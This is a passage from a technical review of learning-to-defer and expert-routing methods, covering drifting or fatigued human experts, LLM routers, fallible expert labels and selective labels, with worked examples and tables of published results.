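where T is the number of cases and ρ limits the size of the inputs. The abstract in the conference proceedings, under the names of Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026), has N × T^(2/3) instead. If the number of options doubles, the older expression doubles and the revised one grows by a factor of about 2.8, or more if B has to grow too. Even with B and ρ equal to 1, the revised expression comes to about 42,000 for seven options and 100,000 cases, so it is too loose to guarantee much on a stream of that length.

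The bound also assumes that one fixed set of weights achieves the lowest possible training loss on every case, so experts may drift only in ways that the features capture. If a radiologist tires and becomes less accurate during the day, fixed weights can represent the decline as long as the features include the time. The assumption fails if accuracy falls for a reason that the features don't reflect.

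Dang and colleagues prove a faster rate of √T under the further condition that the best option holds at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. Each class has a value equal to its probability, and each available expert has a value of one minus the expected cost of asking. Because the class probabilities sum to 1, no expert can hold more than half of the total. For 10,000 cases, the condition can therefore hold only if one class is almost certain and the available experts' values add up to about 0.01 or less. With the fee in the Reuters4 test below, even an expert who guesses among four classes has a value of 0.23. The faster rate therefore does not apply to any system in which deferring is useful, and T^(2/3) is the relevant rate. The paper describes the condition as a theoretical case and does not claim that the experiments meet it.

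**Experiments.** The Reuters4 test used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts. Each expert was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. In the hardest version, each expert's chance of being available started at 70% and then varied over time, while the categories each expert was good at slowly changed. Accuracy rose as more articles arrived, and experts were usually right on the articles they received.

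The test compared the policy only with one that chooses at random. Comparing it with a static rule would also have been informative, because by the end of the test every expert had lost both of their original strengths. A rule that still relied on those strengths would have sent each article to an expert who was guessing. Without that comparison, it is unknown what share of the loss updating recovered.

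The other main test, on CIFAR10H, did include a fixed rule. It used three groups of human labels as experts and added extra errors outside each group's assigned classes, so that each expert was right on about 44% of images. The fixed rule used the model's answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an available expert at random. The last three rows of the table are derived from the published figures for each expert.

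| | Learned policy | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Share of cases deferred | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy on deferred cases | 68% | 40% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | about 14% | about 88% |

The learned policy became much better at choosing experts, but it deferred nearly everything. It was right on 14% of the remaining cases, close to the rate for guessing among ten classes, which suggests that most of them were random draws. A combination might do better than either policy. If the model kept its confident answers and experts who were right 68% of the time handled the other 55% of cases, overall accuracy would be about 77%. The experts and their availability did not change in this test, so it doesn't show how well the policy adapts to drift.

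### Inferring an unconsulted expert's answer

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random trials by learning from an archive. Their system makes numerical forecasts, for example of tomorrow's temperature, and can issue its own forecast or pay for an expert's. The true temperature always becomes known, but the system receives an expert's forecast only if it pays. The archive contains the forecasts of all experts available at the time, so it shows how their forecasts move together.

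The method, L2D-SLDS, fits a switching linear dynamical system to the archive. This is a model with hidden states that change over time. A shared state affects the temperature and all the experts, and each expert also has a private state. A hidden regime, which might correspond to settled or stormy weather, controls how the states change and how noisy the forecasts are. The archive yields several candidate models of this kind. During use, the system repeats four steps:

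1. Predict the temperature and every available expert's forecast from the current estimates of the states.
2. Calculate the expected squared error of each option, add its fee and choose the cheapest.
3. When the true temperature arrives, update all the states, using the temperature and any forecast the system bought.
4. Give more weight to the candidate models that predicted the temperature and the cost of the chosen option well.

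If H is an expert's forecast and Y the true temperature, the expected squared error in step 2 is

(E[H] − E[Y])² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(H, Y).

Suppose Var(Y) is 4, which is also the expected squared error of the system's best forecast. One expert forecasts one degree too high on average, but the forecasts follow the temperature closely, with a variance of 4 and a covariance with the temperature of 3.5. This expert's expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 4 − 7 = 2, so consulting them is worth a fee of up to 2. Another expert has no bias and a variance of only 1, but the forecasts are unrelated to the temperature. This expert's expected squared error is 0 + 1 + 4 − 0 = 5, which is worse than the system's forecast even without a fee.

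**One update.** Suppose the system expects expert A to forecast 21 degrees and expert B to forecast 22. Each forecast has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. The system consults A, who forecasts 23. Within a regime, and leaving aside a transformation that keeps the values in a fixed range, the new estimates for B are

mean: 22 + (3/4) × (23 − 21) = 23.5,

variance: 4 − 3²/4 = 1.75.

The system has learned something about B without consulting B, and the calculation is the same if B is on leave. Because the hidden states persist, part of the change carries over to the system's prediction of B's next forecast.

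The covariance comes from the archive and stays fixed during use. If both experts once relied on the same weather service and B has since switched to another, A's forecast may no longer help predict B's. The correct estimate for B would then still be 22 with a variance of 4, but the system would use 23.5 with a variance of 1.75. Because the method never tries experts at random, it might take a long time to correct this error.

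Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret grows as √T against an oracle that has the same information as the system and can change its choice every round. The bound does not depend directly on how often the best expert changes. One version requires an exactly correct candidate model and observed temperatures that reveal the differences in cost between the options. Another allows approximate models, but their error must shrink in proportion to 1/T, and the archive must be long enough to rule out the poor candidates. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the archive still describes the experts.

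### Forgetting and change detection

A more common approach is to treat each expert as an option in a bandit problem and learn its cost from the rounds in which the system chooses it. LinUCB, the standard method, predicts each option's cost from the features, subtracts a bonus for uncertainty and chooses the lowest total. The bonus makes it try options about which it has little data. Three variants are designed for changing conditions:

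- Discounted LinUCB reduces the weight of old results in every round. With a factor of 0.97, a result loses half its weight after about 23 rounds.
- CUSUM-LinUCB adds up prediction errors in excess of a reference level and discards an expert's history when the sum passes a threshold.
- GLR-LinUCB compares errors before and after each possible change point and discards all histories if the difference is large enough.

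The two change detectors also choose at random in 5% and 10% of rounds respectively, so that they get some results for neglected experts.

Montreuil and colleagues compared L2D-SLDS with these and five other bandit methods on temperature records from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne. Each record had four experts, all simple regression models trained on early data. The table shows average squared error plus fees on later data (lower is better).

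| Method | Delhi | Jena | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2D-SLDS | 0.954 | 2.502 | 2.321 |
| LinUCB | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.394 |
| LinUCB with shared parameters | 0.966 | 2.814 | 2.372 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.992 | 2.930 | 2.360 |
| Ensemble sampling | 1.003 | 2.768 | 2.428 |
| Neural UCB | 0.966 | 2.837 | 2.390 |
| Discounted LinUCB | 1.127 | 2.899 | 2.382 |
| CUSUM-LinUCB | 0.981 | 3.030 | 2.458 |
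| GLR-LinUCB | 0.990 | 2.865 | 2.473 |

L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost on all three records. Its advantage over the best bandit method was 9.6% in Jena but less than 2% in Delhi and Melbourne. In Delhi, where each consultation had a fee of 0.22, it consulted an expert on only eight of 472 days, so its gain over its own forecasts depends on very few decisions. In Jena and Melbourne, consultations were free and it used an expert every time, so those results measure its choice of expert but not its decision whether to defer. In a separate Jena test with varying fees, the share of rounds with a consultation fell from 100% without a fee to 61% at a fee of 0.8 and zero at 6.4. L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost at every fee below 6.4.

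Methods designed for change did little or no better than plain LinUCB. Discounting raised cost in Delhi and Jena and lowered it only slightly in Melbourne, while both change detectors did worse everywhere. This is likely because only the weather changed, not the experts, so much of the discarded data was still useful. Forced exploration also adds fees. In Delhi, random choices in 5% and 10% of rounds would add roughly 0.01 and 0.02, which is most of the gap between the change detectors and LinUCB.

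The researchers also added exploration to L2D-SLDS. One version chose options with higher estimated costs less often but never ruled them out. Its cost was 2.766 in Jena and 2.361 in Melbourne, almost the same as the best bandit methods. In Delhi, it consulted experts on 64% of days and its cost rose to 1.095. Much of the advantage of L2D-SLDS in these tests may therefore come from avoiding exploration, which is safe only while the archive remains a good guide.

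In another test, three of the four experts were absent in turn, each for 15% of the later data. L2D-SLDS again had the lowest cost. Compared with the best of three bandit methods, its cost was 0.954 versus 0.966 in Delhi, 2.906 versus 3.089 in Jena and 2.321 versus 2.355 in Melbourne.

The researchers compared continuing to update the estimates for an absent expert with resetting them when the expert returned. Over the first 20 rounds after each return, the cost was 1.726 with continued updating and 1.987 with a reset in Jena, and 1.766 and 1.859 in Melbourne. The benefit over the whole period was tiny, at 0.009 in Jena and 0.006 in Melbourne, because those rounds were a small part of the total. In Delhi, there was no difference. Continued updating would matter more in a pool where experts come and go every few days.

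A larger pool did not reliably help either. In Jena, the cost fell from 2.50 with four experts to 2.41 with eight, but rose to 2.51 with 64. Each round with 64 experts took about six seconds on one processor, which is acceptable for daily forecasts but too slow for a busy moderation queue.

### Correcting an answer before judging the expert

An expert with large errors can still be useful if the errors are predictable enough to correct. Suppose the system's own forecast has an expected squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a remaining variance of 1, so their expected squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. Subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast reduces this to 1. With a fee of 0.5 for the expert's forecast, error plus fee is 10.5 without the correction and 1.5 with it, so the expert is worth consulting over the system only if the forecast is corrected.

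The system has to learn this correction from answers it has bought, which creates another version of the trap described earlier. Suppose it subtracts nothing from the first answer, then 1, 2 and 2.5 degrees from the next three. The expected squared errors are 10, 5, 2 and 1.25, which average 4.56. Adding the fee brings the average to about 5.06, so a system that relies on it stops asking, even though the expected error and fee for the next answer would have totaled 1.75 or less. The expert looks bad here because the system is still learning how to use the answers, whereas in the earlier trap a lucky start hid the model's errors.

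Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, address this with a method called Response-Aware UCB:

1. Before buying an answer, choose a correction for each available expert. It depends on how far the expert's answer turns out to be from the system's own prediction.
2. Estimate the squared error of the system's own prediction and of each expert's answer after the best correction.
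3. Give each expert a score equal to the expected reduction in error, minus the fee, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Ask the expert with the highest score if that score is positive, and apply the correction. Otherwise, use the system's own prediction.
5. When the true value arrives, update the error estimate for the system's own prediction. After a purchase, also update the corrections and the estimates for the experts.

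In the experiments, each correction has four coefficients, which can remove a constant bias, rescale the disagreement, and make quadratic and cubic adjustments. The system combines a correction learned from the expert's own past answers with one learned from all experts, and gives more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. A new expert can therefore start with the shared correction, while a returning expert resumes with the earlier individual one.

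The method accounts for the trap by enlarging the bonus to cover the total error from unfinished corrections, which it can do because that error grows only with the logarithm of the number of purchases. It also limits the influence of results from unfamiliar kinds of cases, where a poor early correction could distort the estimates most. Regret against an oracle that knows the best expert and the best correction for every case then grows as √T × log T.

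This result assumes a fixed relationship between the features and each expert's best correction. Old answers count as much as new ones, so an unexpected change can make a correction harmful. If the expert in the example switched from 3 degrees too high to 1 degree too low, the raw forecasts would have an expected squared error of 2. Still subtracting 3 degrees would raise it to 17. The method handles experts who leave and return unchanged much better than experts whose errors change.

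**Results.** The team tested the method on one synthetic stream and on temperature records from the same three cities. The experts in Melbourne were simulated sensors with built-in distortions, while those in Jena and Delhi were trained models. The table shows average cost including fees. These costs can't be compared with those in the previous table because the experts, fees and units differ.

| Policy | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
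|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-Aware UCB | 0.081 | 4.491 | 3.728 | 2.592 |
| Ordinary UCB with the same kind of correction | 0.081 | 4.491 | 3.728 | 2.628 |
| Experts take turns, with correction | 0.156 | 5.669 | 3.974 | 2.841 |
| Best of seven bandit methods without correction | 0.083 | 4.614 | 4.022 | 2.637 |
| Never ask an expert | 0.109 | 5.401 | 4.182 | 2.722 |

Response-Aware UCB reduced cost by 2% to 7% compared with the best method that used the experts' answers unchanged. Nearly all of this reduction came from correcting the answers. An ordinary UCB method with the same kind of correction did equally well on three of the four streams, so the special treatment of early correction errors helped only in Delhi. In Jena, letting the experts take turns and correcting their answers worked better than any of the seven methods that chose among uncorrected answers. The synthetic and Melbourne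 streams favor correction because the researchers designed those experts with biases and distortions that a correction can reduce.

Learning which expert to ask can also give worse results than never asking one. On the three temperature records, this happened in 10 of the 21 results from the seven uncorrected bandit methods. Discounting beat a plain LinUCB with separate estimates for each expert only in Delhi, and both change detectors again did worse than plain LinUCB on every stream.

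When Montreuil and colleagues raised the fee in Jena from 0.17 to 8.52, the share of cases with a consultation fell from 96% to 0.1%. They chose new settings for every method at each of six fees, and Response-Aware UCB had the lowest cost each time. An operator whose fees change often would not always have the data to choose new settings for each change.

### What each method needs to observe

The three methods suit different situations, and the amount of available feedback matters more than the differences in their regret bounds.

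| | Varying experts | L2D-SLDS | Response-Aware UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of answer | A class | A number | A number |
| Exploration | Random choices | None | A bonus for uncertain experts |
| Archive of all experts' answers | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Feedback | Whether the chosen answer was right | The true value every time | The true value every time |
| Growth of regret | T^(2/3) | √T | √T × log T |
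| Comparison rule | Best fixed rule | Best choice each round | Best expert and correction each round |
| Drift that the features don't show | Not covered by the guarantee | Covered if the fitted model describes it | Not covered by the guarantee |

Always seeing the true value is a large advantage because the system can measure the error of its own prediction even when it consults an expert, so it only has to learn about the experts. Assuming the true value is always seen is realistic for weather or electricity demand, where the outcome becomes known regardless of who made the forecast.

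None of the three methods works as published in a screening program that gets no label after clearing a woman, because even the random method needs labels showing whether the model was right on the cases it keeps. Random audits of kept cases could supply some of the missing labels, but the updates would then also have to account for the probability of an audit, which the existing proofs do not cover.

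### Routing among language models

Companies that offer several language models face a similar problem. A router sends each request to one of them, often to save money on easy requests, while suppliers change prices, update models and release new ones. Normally, only the chosen model's answer can be evaluated. Unlike a hospital with its radiologists, a company can cheaply send the same request to every model.

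*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) adds gradual forgetting to LinUCB. Old results lose 0.3% of their weight with each request, so a result keeps 37% of its original weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. The router also increases the uncertainty bonus of a model it has not used recently, so that it eventually tries the model again. After 1,000 requests without a trial, the bonus is about 4.5 times as large as it would otherwise be. A limit of about 14 times prevents the bonus from forcing trials regardless of cost.

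This addresses the problem of an expert who improves while not being consulted. But more trials of uncertain models can push spending over the budget. A second mechanism therefore adjusts a penalty on expensive models based on recent spending, much as Reid and colleagues' budget method does. In a test where a model's quality declined, a version without this control detected the decline but spent up to 6.9 times the target amount per request.

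On 1,824 test prompts and three models, ParetoBandit stayed within 0.4% of its budget. Adapting to changes in price and quality raised the average quality score by up to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The router needed about 142 requests to start using a newly added model appropriately. Another language model graded the answers, so the results depend on that grader. The combination of forgetting and budget control lacks a regret guarantee.

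Forgetting did better here than in most of the temperature tests, probably because the models' prices and quality actually changed. An operator should therefore check whether experts are changing before discarding old data about them.

Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, use audits instead of trials on live requests. For a random share ρ of requests, the company runs every model and compares the answers. The router fits its estimates of quality and resource use only to audits from the last W requests. It then assumes the worst plausible quality and the highest plausible cost for each model, so a model with few audits has to prove itself before it gets many requests. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows at most as

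T × √(s/(ρW)) + W × V + √T,

plus a start-up cost, where s is the number of features that matter and V is the total change in the models' quality and cost. Halving the window W halves the second term, because the router forgets outdated results sooner, but raises the first by about 41%. The company would have to double the audit rate to bring the first term back down.

In a simulation with 4,800 requests, four models and two rounds of updates, Lee and Wong used a window of 700 requests. Their router achieved 97–98% of the utility of one that always knew the models' current quality and cost, and did better than a frozen router after the updates. A frozen router may already achieve much of that utility, so the percentage does not measure how much of the gap between the frozen router and the fully informed one was closed. The simulation audited 28% of requests. Running three additional models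 on each of these adds about 0.84 model runs per request, and the comparison does not include the cost of those runs.

Full audits, which grade every model's answer, aren't necessarily more efficient than feedback on the chosen model alone. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* by Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), the regret bound for K models and m rounds of feedback is larger by a factor of √K when each round covers only the chosen model. The router therefore needs K times as many rounds to get the same bound, but each round requires one grade instead of K, so the total number of grades is the same. The company has also already paid for the chosen models' answers. This result does not cover models that change.

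Some loss after each change is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) shows this with a sequence of batches, each with one strong model and several weak ones. The router can identify the strong model only by testing models, so it sends some requests to weak ones. When the next batch has a different strong model, the router has to search again.

Users can sometimes supply the feedback. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026), several models answer the same query and the user ranks the answers, so the router can keep learning as preferences change. The paper measures regret against the best fixed model, which may be a weak standard when preferences change a lot. *OrcaRouter* (2026) lets the operator decide whether, after training on past requests, the router stays frozen or keeps learning from the models the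 router chooses. Running both versions on comparable traffic before and after a model update would measure how much continued learning helps.

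## When the human's answer is wrong or the human changes

Most of the methods so far learn from correct answers. After a deferral, though, a system usually gets only the expert's answer, which may be wrong. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that learning to defer needs correct answers that don't depend on the experts, and that this requirement is often unrealistic. Experts' accuracy can also change over time (expert drift), so even a good estimate of it goes out of date.

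### Checking a model against a fallible expert

Suppose there are two classes, the model is right 95% of the time, the expert is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%.

A system that treats the expert's answers as correct estimates the model's accuracy at 81.5% and the expert's at 100%. With a consultation fee of 0.05, the estimated expected loss is 0.185 for keeping a case and 0.05 for deferring it, so the system defers everything. In fact the model is wrong 5% of the time and the expert 15%, so the true expected losses are 0.05 and 0.20. Each deferral therefore adds 0.15 to the expected loss, and more data labeled by the expert will not reveal the mistake.

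An operator who knows the expert's accuracy e can recover the model's accuracy a from the agreement rate g:

a = (g − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1).

Here that gives (0.815 − 0.15)/0.70 = 95%. Like the inversion used for class proportions, this division magnifies any error in the inputs. An operator who believed the expert was right 90% of the time would estimate the model's accuracy at 89.4%. The estimate is also noisier, so it takes about 6.5 times as many expert answers as answers known to be correct to reach the same precision.

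**Shared errors.** The formula assumes that the model and the expert err independently. If they tend to make errors on the same cases, they agree more often, and the formula makes the model look better than it is. The table compares the model above with a weaker one that shares many of the expert's errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Expert's accuracy | 85% | 85% |
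| Both right | 80.75% | 73.25% |
| Both wrong | 0.75% | 8.25% |
| Only the model right | 14.25% | 6.75% |
| Only the expert right | 4.25% | 11.75% |
| Agreement | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Both models agree with the expert at the same rate, so the formula gives both an accuracy of 95%. Without a fee, the system should trust the strong model over the expert and the expert over the weak model. If the weak model and the expert were wrong together on 12% of cases, they would agree on 89%, and even this uncorrected rate would overstate the weak model's accuracy by nine points.

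Shared errors are likely in practice. A faint lesion can mislead both a radiologist and a model, and a model trained on experts' labels may learn their habits. The expert may also see the model's output before answering. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts use the model's score as one piece of evidence, which can increase agreement between analysts and the model without improving accuracy.

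### Repairing the labels

The best remedy for wrong expert answers is later verification, for example by a biopsy. An operator who only needs to know whether the model or the expert is more accurate can verify just the cases on which the two disagree, because cases on which they agree don't affect the comparison. In the table, the strong model is right in 77% of disagreements and the weak one in 36%. If the operator verifies 20 disagreements and prefers the model only if it was right in at least 12, the chance of a wrong choice is about 3% with either model. At an agreement rate of 81.5%, finding 20 disagreements takes about 108 expert-reviewed cases. The better choice may differ between confidence levels, so each level needs its own sample.

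Second readers are a weaker substitute. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 93.9% of the time. The strong model agrees with that majority on 89.5% of cases, and each reader agrees with it on 87.2%, partly because the majority includes the reader's own vote. Measured this way, the gap between model and reader shrinks from its true 10 points to 2.3, so the choice of reference answer affects the result more than a small fee does. If the readers share errors, the majority vote will contain them too. Majority votes are still commonly treated as the truth. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* uses the majority of three pathologists for one of its datasets and of eight annotators for another.

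A third option is to model how wrong labels arise, as the formula above does. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups of patients is real or comes from biased labels. An error model therefore needs other evidence, such as a closer expert review of some of the records. For a deferral system, reviewing a random subset would give the expert's error rate for each class and show how often the model makes the same mistakes.

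### Outcomes that some decisions prevent

Sometimes the correct answer never becomes known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Leitão and colleagues describe the same problem in fraud detection, where a purchase can be found to be fraudulent only if nobody declines it.

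In the selective-feedback trap described earlier, labels were missing because the model had not deferred the case, and random audits could supply them. A label can also be missing after a deferral, because the expert's decision prevents the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, an audit can add another judge's opinion but can't show what the defendant would have done if released.

The missing outcomes also hide cases the human wrongly declined. Suppose a fraud analyst approves 70 of 100 purchases and declines the other 30, and two of the approved purchases turn out to be fraudulent. The analyst was right on 68 of the 70 approvals, or 97%. Accuracy over all 100 purchases could be anywhere from 68%, if every declined purchase was legitimate, to 98%, if every one was fraudulent.

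*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses loans to show what an operator can still learn. If the loan officer accepts an applicant the model would have rejected, the repayment record shows who was right, but if the officer rejects an applicant the model would have accepted, no one learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Suppose applicants of the second kind make up 10% of the total. The model would have been wrong about all of them if they would all have defaulted, and the officer was wrong about all of them if they would all have repaid. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide, however many applications the lender processes.

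D'Amour discusses a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomized trial to compare two systems that both make live decisions, such as loan officers with and without AI advice. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected share of applicants who would repay. If 60% of applicants in one group get a loan and repay it, and 64% in the other do, the share of applicants wrongly rejected is four percentage points lower under the second system. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many good applicants either system rejected, because the unknown share who would repay cancels out. An operator could compare an old deferral rule with an updated one this way, by letting each decide a random half of the cases. The calculation requires that an applicant's repayment depends only on getting the loan, not on who granted it or on decisions about other applicants.

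When no trial has been run, differences between decision-makers can help evaluate a model. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 while a strict one releases 70. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 the model ranks as riskiest, and compares the failures among the remaining 70 with those among the strict judge's 70. The outcomes are known for both groups because all of these defendants were released. The method cannot assess the release of defendants whom even the lenient judge would detain.

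*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses experts' agreement to fill in missing labels for cases whose outcomes are never observed, such as defendants who are never eligible for bail. Reweighting the observed outcomes cannot represent these cases. If experts would consistently reject a case, the method assumes that the outcome would have been bad. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they have good evidence, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect it and a model updated on them will learn it.

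Statistical corrections for missing outcomes also depend on what the decision-maker saw. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates if the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing and every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. If a judge also acts on unrecorded information, such as a defendant's behavior in court, its method generally gives only a range. How to treat the missing outcomes remains unsettled in both law and statistics. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling denied-bail cases on Pennsylvania court data and assesses whether each is legally legitimate.

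Another approach is to learn from rewards instead of labels. Leitão and colleagues describe a method in which a declined purchase earns zero, an approved legitimate purchase earns revenue, and an approved fraudulent one causes a loss. These rewards are always observable, but they include only the merchant's money, so declining an honest customer's purchase does not count as an error. Like standard learning to defer, the method needs a human prediction for every training case, but fraud analysts may see only the hardest 5% of purchases, and their accuracy on those is weak evidence of their accuracy on the rest.

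### How much experts change

The size of expert drift varies by task and person. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning, 71.70% in the late morning, and higher again in the early afternoon. Time of day did not significantly affect how many lesions they found. A third of the workshop's cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening, so the figures may not apply in a clinic.

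A drop of this size can reverse a deferral decision. Suppose the model gives an image a 20% chance of showing cancer and labels it healthy, so its expected accuracy is 80%. If radiologists recognize 80% of cancers throughout the day, their expected accuracy on this image is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.8274 × 0.80 = 82.2% in the early morning and 73.4% in the late morning. The system should therefore defer the image in the early morning but not in the late morning.

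In actual screening, the effect of time of day depends on experience. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022) reported that less-experienced radiologists called back more women for further imaging when they read three-dimensional mammograms later in the day. It reported no evidence of this increase among radiologists with more than five years of experience. A single fatigue curve for a whole department would therefore be wrong for many of its members.

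Large drift can also be rare. Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 people who had each labeled 200 images for CIFAR10H. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session, and half of those had failed the dataset's attention checks.

### A deferral score that follows the expert

Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, uses the expert's recent record as an input to the deferral rule. It processes cases in order:

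1. Convert the case into features and calculate the model's class scores as usual.
2. Feed the features into a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next. The network also receives the expert's last observed result, right or wrong.
3. Calculate a "defer" score from the updated summary and compare it with the class scores, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method.
4. If the system deferred and later learns whether the expert was right, store the new result. Otherwise, keep the old one.

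If the expert currently has a probability α of being right and the model's top class has probability η, training pushes the "defer" score towards α/(1 + α) and the class score towards η/(1 + α). Suppose η is 0.80. With α at 0.85, the "defer" score is 0.459 and the class score is 0.432, so the system defers. If α falls to 0.70, the scores become 0.412 and 0.471, and the system classifies the case itself.

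The network's parameters stay fixed during use. It can react to a change without retraining, but only in ways it learned from its training sequences. Training also requires the expert's answer to every case, so the researchers simulated the experts. For comparison, they built a simpler version that has a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence and follows a learned schedule without using feedback.

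**Image classification.** The main test used sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three of the 18 annotators with large drops. Annotator 454 started nearly perfect and then declined sharply, annotator 1004 had a temporary lapse, and annotator 54 declined late and partly recovered. The table shows the gain in system accuracy over a static rule, in percentage points.

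| Version | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.94 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 3.32 | 2.15 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 2.96 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Recurrent, with feedback, on real answers | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row shows results from replaying the annotators' actual answers, which also reflect which images each person found difficult. The gains are similar to those in the simulation, but with only 200 answers per person, annotator 54's gain is within the margin of error.

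Withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. When the expert followed the same pattern as in training, the position in the sequence already provided most of the information the network needed. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from learning the pattern in advance rather than from observing the expert during use.

Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern. The researchers lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five images in a row. During this drop, the recurrent network with feedback outperformed the same network without it by 0.58 points for annotator 454, 0.39 for annotator 1004 and 0.20 for annotator 54. The learned schedule still did at least as well as the network with feedback. During the drop, it gained 2.80, 1.38 and 0.15 points over the static rule for the three annotators, compared with 2.43, 0.74 and 0.15 for the network.

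The recurrent network was also less reliable on sequences longer than those in training. When the researchers added ten images and lowered annotator 54's accuracy on them by 10 points, the network did 1.58 points worse than the static rule. The schedule version, which reused its last output, still did slightly better than the static rule.

Delays reduced the benefit of feedback more than errors did. For annotator 454, delivering results every ten images cut the gain from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random cut it only to 0.27. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Random reversals are also milder than the shared errors described above, which all push in the same direction. In a hospital, verification can take weeks, so feedback about a tiring radiologist would arrive long after the shift had ended.

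**Chest X-rays.** On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings, the expert's drift followed a working week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose first drafts differed more from the final reports as each day went on, with some recovery around midday. AUROC measured how well the system's scores separated X-rays with a finding from those without it. EDA-L2D, which trained a separate system for each weekday, raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. With a drift pattern from emergency-department reports, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.806. The schedule version scored 0.001 higher in both cases.

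These gains are weak evidence about real radiologists, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the drift. They first scaled the pattern to the range of accuracies measured for three radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%. Those changes were too small to alter the deferral decisions over the week, so they widened the range to 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test. The lack of effect at the original scale suggests that ordinary variation within a week may not justify a time-dependent rule.

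The last test, on hate speech, used sequences of ten tweets and three invented curves for the expert's accuracy. EDA-L2D beat the static rule by 1.35 points when the expert declined steadily, 1.33 when the expert warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 when the expert improved with practice. The schedule version gained 0.92, 1.22 and 0.40 points, respectively. All three curves cross the model's accuracy of about 88%. If an expert stays better than the model on every case, or stays worse on every case, drift never changes the right decision and tracking it gains nothing.

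### Fatigue that depends on workload

In Mou and colleagues' tests, the expert tires with time, whatever the system does. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* assumes instead that each deferral tires the expert a little. Its method, FALCON, counts the cases the expert has handled in the session, ρ. After a short warm-up, the expert's accuracy is

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − m))),

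where w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracy, m is the workload at which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, k = 0.1 and m = 37.5, accuracy is about 96% after 20 cases and 77% after 50.

Deferring a case therefore makes the expert less accurate on later ones. Suppose the expert has handled 20 cases and will get 30 more. One extra deferral now moves each of those 30 cases one step further down the accuracy curve, which adds w(20) − w(50), or about 0.19, expected errors in total. The expert would be right on the extra case 96% of the time, but the system should defer it only if the model's accuracy on it is below about 77%. A rule based only on the current case would use 96% as its threshold and tire the expert with cases the model could have handled.

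FALCON learns such a policy by reinforcement learning. It tries out decisions in simulated sessions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high total accuracy. Penalties keep the number of deferrals within a chosen range. The researchers varied the fatigue curve between sessions so that the policy would also suit new experts.

The tests measured average accuracy across all possible shares of deferred cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best of four earlier methods scored 71.0. On colon tissue, emotion and microscope images, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. The lead depended on how fast the expert tired. When every method trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON's lead on CIFAR-100 was 0.8 points with an expert who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

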